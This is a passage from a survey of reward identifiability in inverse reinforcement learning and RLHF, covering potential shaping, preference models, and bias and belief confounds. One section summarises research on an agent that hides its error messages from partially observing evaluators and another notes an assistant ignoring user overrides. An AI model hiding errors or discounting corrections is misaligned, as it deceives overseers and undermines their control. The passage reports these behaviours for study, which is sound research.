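The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. For any numbers assigned to the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function has the same averages as the true one in the old environment and has the assigned numbers as its averages in the new one. The proof needs only two equations for each of these actions, one for the old average and one for the new. The equations can always be solved together because the two sets of probabilities differ.

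This is a worst case, because the theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If the timetable raised the chance of making the connection only from 50 to 51 per cent, the average would be 0.02*x*. A developer who knew that *x* was between −1 and 1 would be wrong by at most 0.04. The theorem also applies only to behaviour and other data that depend on average rewards. Comparisons of paths can show directly that making the connection is better than missing it, but they give no information about outcomes that the old timetable made impossible.

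The theorem depends on rewards that can vary with the next state. If a reward depends only on the current state and the action, each action in a given state has only one reward, so there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Researchers often make this assumption for convenience, but it may be false. For example, a traveller who cares about making a connection values boarding the train differently depending on the timetable. The researcher could instead treat "at the interchange in time" and "at the interchange too late" as separate states, but would then need data that distinguish them.

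Even when the assumption holds, potentials can lead the assistant to choose badly if an action's outcome changes. Suppose the assistant has learned a reward of 9 for boarding the York train at home and −9 for boarding the Edinburgh train at York. Engineering works then divert the first train to a station with no onward service. Boarding it still earns 9, but the traveller never reaches York, where the −9 would have cancelled this out. The assistant would therefore choose this useless train over the coach. Potential shaping in its original form avoids this problem because the adjustment depends on where the train goes, whereas a reward that depends only on the state and action stays the same when the destination changes.

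### When several environments give one answer

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards fit one person's noisily rational behaviour when rewards depend on the state and action. If *π(a | s)* is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and λ measures the noise, the rewards that fit are

*f(s, a)* = λ log *π(a | s)* + *v(s)* − γ × (the average of *v* over the next states).

Here *v* can be any function of the state, and it is the person's expected return from that state, including the bonus for randomness. One number per state is therefore free. With 10 stations and 4 trains from each, there are 40 rewards. The 4 probabilities at each station must add up to one, so the behaviour provides only 30 independent probabilities and leaves 10 numbers free.

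A second environment can remove almost all of this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors, their behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The reward cannot be identified if nontrivial potentials in the two environments, possibly different ones, would change it in the same way. In the coach example, rewards of (0, 1) and (9, −9) predict the same choices when γ is 0.9 but different choices when γ is 0.5, so observing choices at both values can distinguish them.

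The second environment also has to differ enough from the first. If two timetables are almost identical, a small error in the estimated choice frequencies can cause a large error in the reward. When rewards also depend on the next state, we may need more environments. For the tight connection, if we knew that the average reward was 0 at even odds and 0.2 at 60 per cent, we could solve for the two rewards, 1 and −1. An action with five possible outcomes would need at least five sets of odds.

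*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how quickly a system can learn a person's reward if it can design the tasks. The paper assumes that the person acts optimally and that their own reward depends only on the state. Each task adds a known reward to it. In every state, the person can stay for good or move to a reference state worth zero. If the traveller stays in York when the task subtracts 0.5 from York's reward, York must be worth at least 0.5. The next task can then subtract 0.75. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so ten tasks narrow a range from −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002. The known rewards also fix the scale of the person's reward, which optimal behaviour alone would not do.

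Real systems rarely get to choose their tasks. If the same task keeps coming up, the reward may never become identifiable, but the system can copy what the person did. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, which are tasks where the system does worse than the person would by more than a tolerance *ε*. Whatever tasks arise, the number of mistakes their algorithm makes grows at most in proportion to *d*² log(*d*/*ε*), where *d* is the number of states or features. In the worst case, any algorithm's number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* log(1/*ε*).

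Behaviour in a single environment can be enough to fix the reward if the environment has the right structure. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies noisily rational behaviour with a deadline. If actions have deterministic outcomes and there is one starting state, the probability of each path is proportional to the exponential of its return. The behaviour therefore determines the returns of all complete paths up to a shared additive constant. A researcher can then find the reward of each step by solving a set of linear equations, but only if the possible paths are varied enough.

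The deadline helps because the traveller has fewer future rewards to consider as it approaches. On the last step, only that step's reward and the final reward matter. If the researcher knows the final reward, behaviour on this step shows how the actions differ in immediate reward, and earlier behaviour shows how the traveller weighs immediate reward against future reward. Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes and give simple sufficient conditions for cases where outcomes are certain. For example, if the traveller can wait at the starting station and can reach every other station within three legs, watching four steps is enough.

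The method fails if movement through the network is periodic. Suppose every train runs from the coast to an inland station or back. If γ is 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every departure from the coast and subtracting 10 from every inland departure does not change behaviour, so no amount of observation can rule out this change.

The method can also fail when outcomes are uncertain, because behaviour cannot reveal a preference about something the person has no power to influence. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the next state is completely random whatever the person does, and one state is worth 10 more than the others. The person cannot reach that state more often, so they behave exactly as they would if all the states were equally good.

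### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

Developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They usually assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. They measure this by regret, the total amount by which the actions in a clip reduce the expected return, each compared with the best action.

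Suppose a van starts five steps from its goal and loses 1 for every step it takes, with no discounting. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps further away. The rewards sum to −2 in both clips, so the standard model predicts a 50 per cent split. The first clip has no regret. The second leaves the van seven steps from the goal, so it would lose 9 over the whole trip instead of 5, a regret of 4. With Bradley-Terry noise, the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

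Knox and colleagues define a preference model as identifiable if unlimited comparisons between clips of equal length determine which policies are optimal. They prove that the model based on sums can fail to be identifiable in three situations.

The first case is noiseless preferences, as in the tight-connection example. A second proof uses only certain outcomes. Suppose a direct leg has a reward of −2, and the alternative is two short legs worth −0.5 each. Each short leg beats the direct one, and together they total −1, so the two-leg route is better. If the short legs were worth −1.5 each, each would still beat the direct leg, but together they would total −3, so the direct route would be better. Comparisons of single legs cannot distinguish these cases.

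The second situation is a task that can take a varying number of steps. Adding 2 to every reward would turn the van's −1 per step into +1. Two clips of equal length would gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences would not change, but the best policy would be to drive around for ever. This does not contradict the theorem that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step, because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of different lengths, and comparing those would expose the added constant.

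In the third situation, each clip has only one step, which is how developers commonly treat a chatbot's answer. The sum is then a single undiscounted reward, so the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor, even though changing that factor may change which policies are optimal.

The regret model passes the test in all these situations. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the most preferred clips show all the optimal actions. Any reward function that predicts the same preferences must therefore have the same optimal policies. This holds with or without noise, but it requires people to recognise the best actions when they see them. The preferences still don't determine the reward itself, because potential shaping leaves regret unchanged, so a reward learned this way can lead to the wrong behaviour in a new environment.

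To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the model based on sums and 0.69 for coin-tossing. These losses mean that they typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent, respectively. People's choices reflected more than the sum of rewards, but neither model predicted them very well. With training sets of 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal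 driving. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the model based on sums. Without those comparisons, that model led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

The participants knew the true rewards and the outcome of every action was certain, so the experiment does not show whether people prefer a good decision with bad luck to a bad decision with good luck. It also compares only two of many possible decision rules, and a researcher who assumes the wrong rule may misread even unlimited data.

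### What a takeover can reveal

None of these theorems deals directly with takeovers, so what follows is inference from them. Suppose a driver supervises a self-driving car and takes over whenever it gets too close to a lorry. The record then contains the driver's actions in the states they pass through while steering. If the driver is noisily rational, they sometimes try every action, so unlimited takeovers would eventually cover every state they can reach from the states where takeovers begin. Potentials and redistribution would remain undetermined in those states, as they do with any other behaviour.

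A careful driver never steers into a ditch. Skalse and colleagues show that if someone behaves optimally, the rewards in states they never visit are almost unconstrained. The only restriction is that going there must not be worth more than what the person did. Suppose the driver's best action is worth 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A learned reward could then make being in the ditch worth 100, provided that the reward for steering into it was below −90. This reward would fit every takeover. A car that maximised it would stay out of the ditch in normal conditions, but if the car slid in on ice, it would have no incentive to leave.

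Takeovers also come from an unusual set of states. The driver intervenes near lorries and never on an empty road, so the record doesn't show how they would trade speed against comfort when the road is empty. The absence of a takeover is some evidence that the car was doing well enough, but it is as hard to interpret as the acceptance of a proposal.

In the closest match in this literature, a version of the problem studied by Amin and colleagues, a person checks each of the system's actions. When an action is worse than the best one by more than the tolerance, the person demonstrates what to do from that state. A demonstration from the start of the task would be less useful, because the person might never get into the same difficulty. Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes in this version too, but they do not show that the reward becomes identifiable. Once the car stops making mistakes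 on familiar roads, the person stops taking over, and any remaining ambiguity about the reward can still matter on an unfamiliar road.

The theorems about behaviour assume that the person makes all the later decisions, but a driver who takes over from a car and then hands back control has to plan for what the car will do. If they distrust it at roundabouts, they may take a longer road that avoids them before handing back control. A system that assumed they would drive the whole way would conclude that they like the longer road. Asking the driver to finish some journeys themselves would help separate a preference about roads from distrust of the car.

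## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes and mistaken beliefs?

Most of the results so far assume a decision rule, usually that people maximise their reward with some random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as misreading the same timetable every week. If we don't know the decision rule either, the same behaviour fits many more rewards, including the opposite of what the person wants.

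### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a decision rule

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer has nothing left to learn about the behaviour and only has to explain it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Behaviour is the output of a decision rule that takes a reward function as its input. The rule contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors.
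2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision rule turns that reward into that behaviour.
3. Some absurd explanations of the behaviour are about as simple as the simplest explanation that fits.
4. Reversing both the reward and the decision rule gives an explanation about as simple as the original.
5. The explanation that people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

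Step 2 holds because the rule could ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour in question. Every reward is then compatible with that behaviour, so behaviour alone does not restrict the reward.

Suppose the traveller takes the direct train, *a*, from Monday to Thursday. On Fridays they misread the timetable and take *c*, which has two changes. Let *R* be the reward that gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. At least four explanations fit:

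| Decision rule | Reward | What an assistant maximising this reward would book on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for the highest reward but misreads the Friday timetable | *R* | *a* |
| Aims for the lowest reward but misreads the Friday timetable | The opposite of *R* | *d* |
| Always takes the itinerary with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the traveller takes, 0 for the rest | *c* |
| Follows a fixed habit whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Any of them |

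When we assumed that people were noisily rational, watching them in a second environment could remove most of the ambiguity about their reward. A second environment does not help here, because the observer already knows what the traveller would do under every timetable, and all four explanations predict those choices correctly.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which one is right, because very different explanations can be almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the reward and the rule. Given the shortest program for any explanation that fits, a few more lines can run the rule on the reward, record the resulting behaviour, and output a habit that reproduces it, together with a reward of zero. The habit explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one, and so is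 the explanation that rewards whatever the traveller does. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs to the program, one on the reward and one inside the rule.

How long "a few lines" is depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which these basic operations are short. That seems fair, since designing the other language would require already knowing the answer. Simplicity still doesn't identify the correct explanation if we count the program's running time as well as its length. Nor does it help to penalise complexity in only the reward or only the decision rule, because a reward of zero is as simple as a reward can be, and "take the highest reward" is a very simple rule.

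Armstrong and Mindermann offer step 5 only as a conjecture. Their main reason for it is that a reasonable explanation must include a lot of detail about people's errors. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to state the size of this bias for each person and product. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so behaviour alone may not supply these details. The argument doesn't depend heavily on the conjecture. A preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations if step 5 is true, and it still fails to select the reasonable one if step 5 is false, because all of them are then roughly equally simple.

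This distinction is important for a system that people correct, because an assistant that treats an override as a mistake has a reason to ignore it. If the traveller replaces *a* with *c* on a Friday, booking *a* anyway is helpful under the first explanation in the table and disobedient under the third.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge what others want and when they are mistaken all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely.

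Fairly weak assumptions rule out some of the explanations in the table. If we assume that people do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random, the traveller cannot be aiming for the lowest reward. The traveller's weekly average is 3.6 under *R*, compared with 2.5 for random choices, but −3.6 under the opposite of *R*, compared with −2.5. Assuming that the traveller cares about something rules out the reward of zero. Neither assumption rules out the reward that gives 1 to whatever the traveller does. For that we need to restrict the reward itself, for example by assuming that the traveller likes a direct train equally on every day of the week.

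In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more general assumption, resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. On this view, a habit can be a sensible way to avoid planning every journey, and choices that people have thought about for longer deserve more weight as evidence. They argue that this assumption may avoid the non-identifiability that a simplicity preference leaves. It excludes the traveller who aims for the lowest reward, but only because it assumes that people pursue what they want, so it is a normative assumption too. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

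Researchers could instead measure the decision rule separately, in tasks where they know the reward. For instance, they could pay the traveller £4 for choosing *a* in a booking game, £3 for *b*, £2 for *c* and £1 for *d*. If the traveller still took *c* from the Friday timetable, that would be good evidence of misreading. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using simulated planners with known biases. Learning the decision rule could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong rule. But to learn it they had to use a neural network that planned only approximately, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain.

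Even with a perfect planner, the method relies on people using the same decision rule in the game as in life. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the data don't exclude an implausible rule that seeks high rewards in the game and low ones everywhere else. Smaller differences are quite likely. For example, someone may read a timetable more carefully when a researcher pays them for each answer.

### Partial rankings from inconsistent choices

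Some economists try to recover only the part of a ranking that can be inferred despite people's mistakes. Suppose the traveller from Record C, who chooses *a* from {*a, b*}, *b* from {*b, c*} and *c* from {*a, c*}, also chooses *a* from {*a, b, c*}.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This traveller never takes *b* when *a* is available, and never takes *c* when *b* is available, so *a* ranks above *b* and *b* above *c*. The method leaves *a* and *c* unranked, because the traveller took *c* from one menu that contained both and *a* from the other. If the record covers every menu, the ranking cannot contain a cycle, because each option in the cycle would rank below another, and the person could then choose nothing from a menu of just those options. But the ranking can be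 very incomplete, so Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to discard choices that other evidence shows to be mistaken. The result then depends on that evidence.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes instead that the person has a complete ranking but may overlook some options. Its only restriction on attention is that removing an overlooked option does not change which of the others the person notices. When *b* disappears from {*a, b, c*}, the traveller switches from *a* to *c*, so they must have noticed *b* on the larger menu and ranked *a* above it. Nothing else about the ranking follows, because the traveller may have overlooked *c* when choosing *b*, or *a* when choosing *c*.

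From the same four choices, Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks *b* above *c*, while Masatlioglu and colleagues' method allows *c* to be first, second or last. Neither method resolves Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because both assume that people choose what they prefer among the options they notice. If someone aimed for the worst option, both methods would infer the reverse of their true ranking.

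### Is a weak preference a close call or a hidden difference?

People can also overlook part of an option. For example, hurried annotators may miss a serious error in a chatbot's answer and choose that answer about as often as a correct one. A reward model that uses Bradley-Terry will then give the two answers almost equal scores.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes such choices with the formula

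log-odds of a choice = default + attention × reward gap.

The reward gap is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought. Attention, which is zero or positive, determines how much that gap affects the choice. The default covers everything else that pushes the choice one way, such as the order of the answers. Xing borrows the equation's form from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of obtaining it. Xing presents the equation as a simplified model and does not fully derive it from the theory.

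If people choose answer *a* over *b* 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 1. Any of these combinations would produce that figure:

| Default | Attention | Reward gap | Which answer is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *a*, slightly |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | *a*, by a lot |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | *b* |
| 1 | 0 | Anything | Unknown |

Xing proves that this freedom extends to a whole set of comparisons. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some defaults will fit every choice probability exactly. More labels of the same kind don't help, because they only make the estimates of the log-odds more precise. If we assume that all the defaults are zero, the majority choice in each pair shows which answer is better, but the size of each gap still can't be determined as long as attention can differ between pairs.

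A Bradley-Terry model can get the ranking wrong even when most people prefer the better answer in every pair. In an example from Xing, the true rewards of answers *A*, *B* and *C* are 2, 1 and 0. At one of the preference strengths Xing checks, *A* beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, but *B* beats *C* 88 per cent of the time because people find that difference easy to see. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for *A*, 1.11 for *B* and 0 for *C*. The model ranks *B* first because *B*'s wide margin over *C* outweighs its narrow loss to *A*.

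Lower attention also increases the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better. This number grows with the inverse square of the product of attention and the reward gap. When the product is 0.1, keeping the chance of error at 5 per cent takes at least 324 labels. If attention then falls to a tenth and the reward gap stays the same, it takes at least 32,400.

Xing recommends collecting evidence about how people reach their decisions, such as response times or measures of effort, and using oversight methods that direct people's attention to the differences that matter. He illustrates the use of response times with an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. The choice carried 0.33 bits of information about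 which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of this gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

This is encouraging, but Xing does not prove that response times would make the reward identifiable. The experiment's participants judged angles, which is a different task from judging answers, and nothing they judged contained a hidden flaw. An annotator who misses an error may choose quickly and confidently, so a fast response could mean either that the difference is obvious or that the annotator never saw it.

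Xing also looks for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the cyclic part of the log-odds made up 4.2 per cent of the total, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected by chance (*p* = 0.008). So no single set of scores fits the votes exactly, although the best set comes close. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the excess was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The votes also combine many people and many questions, which can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention.

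### How beliefs and values can stand in for each other

Mistaken beliefs cause a similar confusion, because a high estimate of a risk has the same effect on choices as a strong dislike of the outcome. Suppose the assistant proposes a tight connection that saves the traveller an hour. The traveller thinks they will miss it 20 per cent of the time, and considers missing it 5 times as bad as saving the hour is good. The expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1, equal to the benefit, so they will override any riskier connection that saves an hour. Someone who estimates every risk at a quarter of that level, but considers a missed connection 20 times as bad as saving the hour is good, has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1 and will override the same proposals, because the choices depend only on the product of the two numbers.

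The difference matters when the assistant has better information than the traveller. If the connection actually fails 10 per cent of the time, the first traveller would be better off taking it, since the expected loss is half the benefit, but the second would not, since their expected loss is twice the benefit.

In the most extreme case, the same act can fit opposite rewards, depending on what the person believes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe, based on her cards, that his hand is unlikely to be better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the one hand that would beat hers. We could tell these explanations apart if we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, but to see that, we would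 need to know what the steps of her reasoning represented.

### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

If people's beliefs are accurate, uncertainty makes their values easier to infer. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell use the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating someone who is not having one or by failing to treat someone who is. If the losses from these errors are *c* and 1 − *c* respectively, the doctor does best by treating everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. A doctor who treats patients once that probability reaches 20 per cent therefore considers a missed heart attack 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

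Obvious cases give no information about *c*, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't, however they weigh the two errors. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is this clear, no method can reliably estimate *c*, however many decisions it uses. The number of decisions needed depends on how many patients have a probability close to the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their bound implies that 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the number rises to 738.

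Uncertainty also makes some mistakes detectable. A busy doctor who looks only at heart rate and blood pressure will treat two patients with the same readings alike, even if their heart traces differ. This pattern can show what the doctor is ignoring. A researcher who knows which information the doctor uses can recalculate the probabilities from that information alone and estimate *c* as before. If the researcher has to work out which information the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed grows much faster with the desired precision, and the result requires an extra technical condition. If the researcher knows only that the doctor's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible ones, *c* cannot be identified even from unlimited data.

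This assumes that the doctor and the researcher both know the true probabilities. If the doctor overestimates risk, so that a 20 per cent chance seems like 50 per cent, they will start treating patients at a true risk of 20 per cent even if they consider the two errors equally bad. The researcher will then wrongly infer that the doctor considers one error 4 times as bad as the other.

### Testing whether a judge's beliefs are accurate

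Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks instead whether accurate beliefs could explain a set of decisions at all. His main application is to judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. A judge who wants to avoid misconduct, such as defendants failing to appear in court, should release those whose risk is below some threshold and detain those above it. The average risk must then be at or below the threshold among the people released and at or above it among those detained. This holds even if the judge has information the researcher lacks.

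To apply the test, the researcher compares groups whose differences should matter to the judge only as signs of risk. Suppose 40 per cent of the people the judge releases from one group fail to appear, while at most 36 per cent of those the judge detains from another group would have failed to appear. The judge's risk threshold for detention would have to be at least 40 per cent and at most 36 per cent, which is impossible. No trade-off between freedom and risk can justify these decisions if the judge's beliefs are accurate.

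Nobody sees whether detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. But if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, other judges' decisions can put an upper limit on how many would have. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 per cent of one group of defendants, and 20 per cent of those released fail to appear. That is 18 per cent of the group, so even if everyone in the remaining 10 per cent would have failed to appear, the rate for the whole group is at most 28 per cent. A stricter judge releases half the group, and 20 per cent of those fail to appear, which is 10 per cent of the group. That leaves at most 18 per cent of the group who were detained and would have failed to appear, or 36 per cent of those detained.

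Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct by defendants. This estimate depends on an assumption about what judges care about. If a judge wants to treat two groups of defendants differently for reasons other than their risk of misconduct, the judge's decisions can look like prediction mistakes even when the predictions are accurate.

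A travel log could support the same test without the problem of unseen outcomes, because the train runs whether or not the traveller is on it. If the traveller accepts connections at one station that fail 40 per cent of the time, but overrides connections at another that fail 10 per cent of the time and would be equally bad to miss, their beliefs are probably wrong about at least one station. But someone who overestimates every risk by the same factor would pass this test, because they behave exactly like someone with accurate beliefs and a stronger dislike of missed connections. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two travellers above, with their 20 and 5 per cent. To tell them apart, we would have to find out what they believe, for instance by asking how likely they think they are to miss the train.

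### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who train AI systems often have to guess what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. If an installation fails and the agent hides the error, the log doesn't mention the package, and the evaluator may think the agent never tried to install it. Standard training rewards whatever looks best to the evaluator, so the agent learns to hide its errors if the evaluator is not suspicious enough.

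Lang and colleagues compare two systems whose evaluators see only a log of the work. One is optimal according to the evaluators' feedback but not according to the true reward, and the other is optimal according to the true reward but ranked lower by the feedback. They prove that, compared with the second system, the first must make evaluators overestimate its performance more, give up some real performance so that they underestimate it less, or both. For example, an agent gives up real performance when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it has done the work. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

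They then ask how much developers could learn if they knew exactly what evaluators believed on seeing each log. Apart from a shared constant, the choices determine the average value of the events that could have produced a log, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, values of 6 for an honest success and 4 for one with suppressed errors average 5, but so do values of 0 and 10 respectively. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors, even though the developers had modelled the evaluator correctly.

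The ambiguity sometimes disappears because the total reward is a sum whose parts also occur in other situations. In a simplified example, an agent installs two packages, and the log includes the second result only if the first installation fails. When the first fails, evaluators' choices show that success with the second package is worth 2. Their choices also show that they value the log with a first success 4 higher than the one with two failures. If they think the second package has an even chance of success when the log omits it, that accounts for 1 of the 4, so the first package is worth 3. This works only if the second package is worth the same whether or not the first is installed. If it were useless without the first, the developers would know only the average of two unknown values, that of the first package alone and that of both together.

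The developers also need to know the evaluators' beliefs. If evaluators actually put the chance of success at 60 per cent, the first package is worth 2.8 instead of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated values. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four small simulations where standard training failed. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory implied that some ambiguity remained. In practice, beliefs would vary between evaluators, and nobody knows them precisely.

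### What raters believe about the system they are training

A rater who sees everything that happened may still have to guess what the system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road inland. Two raters with the same wishes may choose differently, because one who thinks the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, and one who expects it to make mistakes should prefer the inland road. Knox and colleagues' regret model assumes that raters imagine perfect driving from then on. Dandekar and colleagues instead use the driving that the rater expects.

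To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed people pairs of simulated driving clips in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After attention checks, 146 of 259 participants had usable data, and the researchers analysed 46 per group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen safe driving (*p* = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

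The researchers attribute the difference to beliefs about the car, and participants' written comments after the videos support this. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety, at least for a while, and that too would lead them to prefer the cautious clip. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs and values can be confused, but doesn't fully separate them.

In another simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent acted at random and how often the rater thought it did. When the agent acted at random half the time, a rater who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who assumed it never did. But when the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, the rater who assumed it never did produced the higher return, 3.1 compared with 1.5. So accurate beliefs about a system do not always lead to the best training, at least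 with the learning method they used.

### Are choices the right evidence for values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a preference leaves out why the person ranks one thing above another. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that concepts such as honesty or helpfulness carry much more meaning than "better". Two travellers may both take the direct train every time, one to avoid carrying a suitcase between platforms and the other to have four uninterrupted hours for work. Their choices will match until the direct train loses its tables and power sockets. A system given their reasons would predict that change, unlike one given only their ranking.

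This resembles a missing feature in a robot's reward function, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that adding features isn't enough. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. A utility function also assumes that people can always weigh their values against each other. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good.

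Choices are poor evidence that someone cannot compare two countries to live in, because they eventually have to live somewhere. One possible test is to improve one option slightly. If the person is indifferent between the countries, a small increase in salary in one should make them choose it, but if they cannot compare the countries, it may change nothing. In Luce's theory of semiorders, however, small improvements also change nothing because people do not notice them, so the same choices fit both explanations.

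As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. This model could represent the two travellers' different reasons, but it has more unknown parts than a reward and a decision rule, so choices alone would identify it even less well. They accept that decisions may not provide enough information about people's evaluative concepts, and suggest that language models, which learn from human writing how people use words such as "helpful", could supply some of the missing information. A system would then rely on what people generally mean by a word, and would still have to find out which considerations mattered to this traveller on this journey.

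## What if the record mixes several people's preferences, or preferences that change?

Developers usually train a reward model on choices from many annotators, with nothing in the model's input to identify who made each choice. Suppose three colleagues share one account with the travel assistant, and the log doesn't record who is travelling. One ranks the itineraries *a, b, c*, another *b, c, a* and the third *c, a, b*. Each colleague is consistent, but two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. If they travel equally often, the pooled log contains a cycle in which each option beats the next two thirds of the time.

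This cycle of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle. No single ranking agrees with all three majorities, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three itineraries equal scores. An assistant trained on those scores would treat the itineraries as equally good, even though each colleague has a preference among them.

### What a single score does to a divided group

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day or the instructions they were following. The paper proves that if the data cover every pair equally, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. This ranking corresponds to a well-known voting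 rule.

The best fit makes each option's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their actual win rates. In the three-way cycle, each itinerary wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. Every itinerary's average win rate is therefore one half, so all three scores are equal.

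The Borda count can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose three colleagues rank the itineraries *a, b, c* and two rank them *b, c, a*. Then *a* beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, while *b* beats *a* only 40 per cent of the time but always beats *c*, for an average of 70 per cent. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for *b*, 1.24 for *a* and 0 for *c*, so the assistant would propose *b*, although three of the five colleagues prefer *a*. Without the comparisons involving *c*, it would have proposed *a*.

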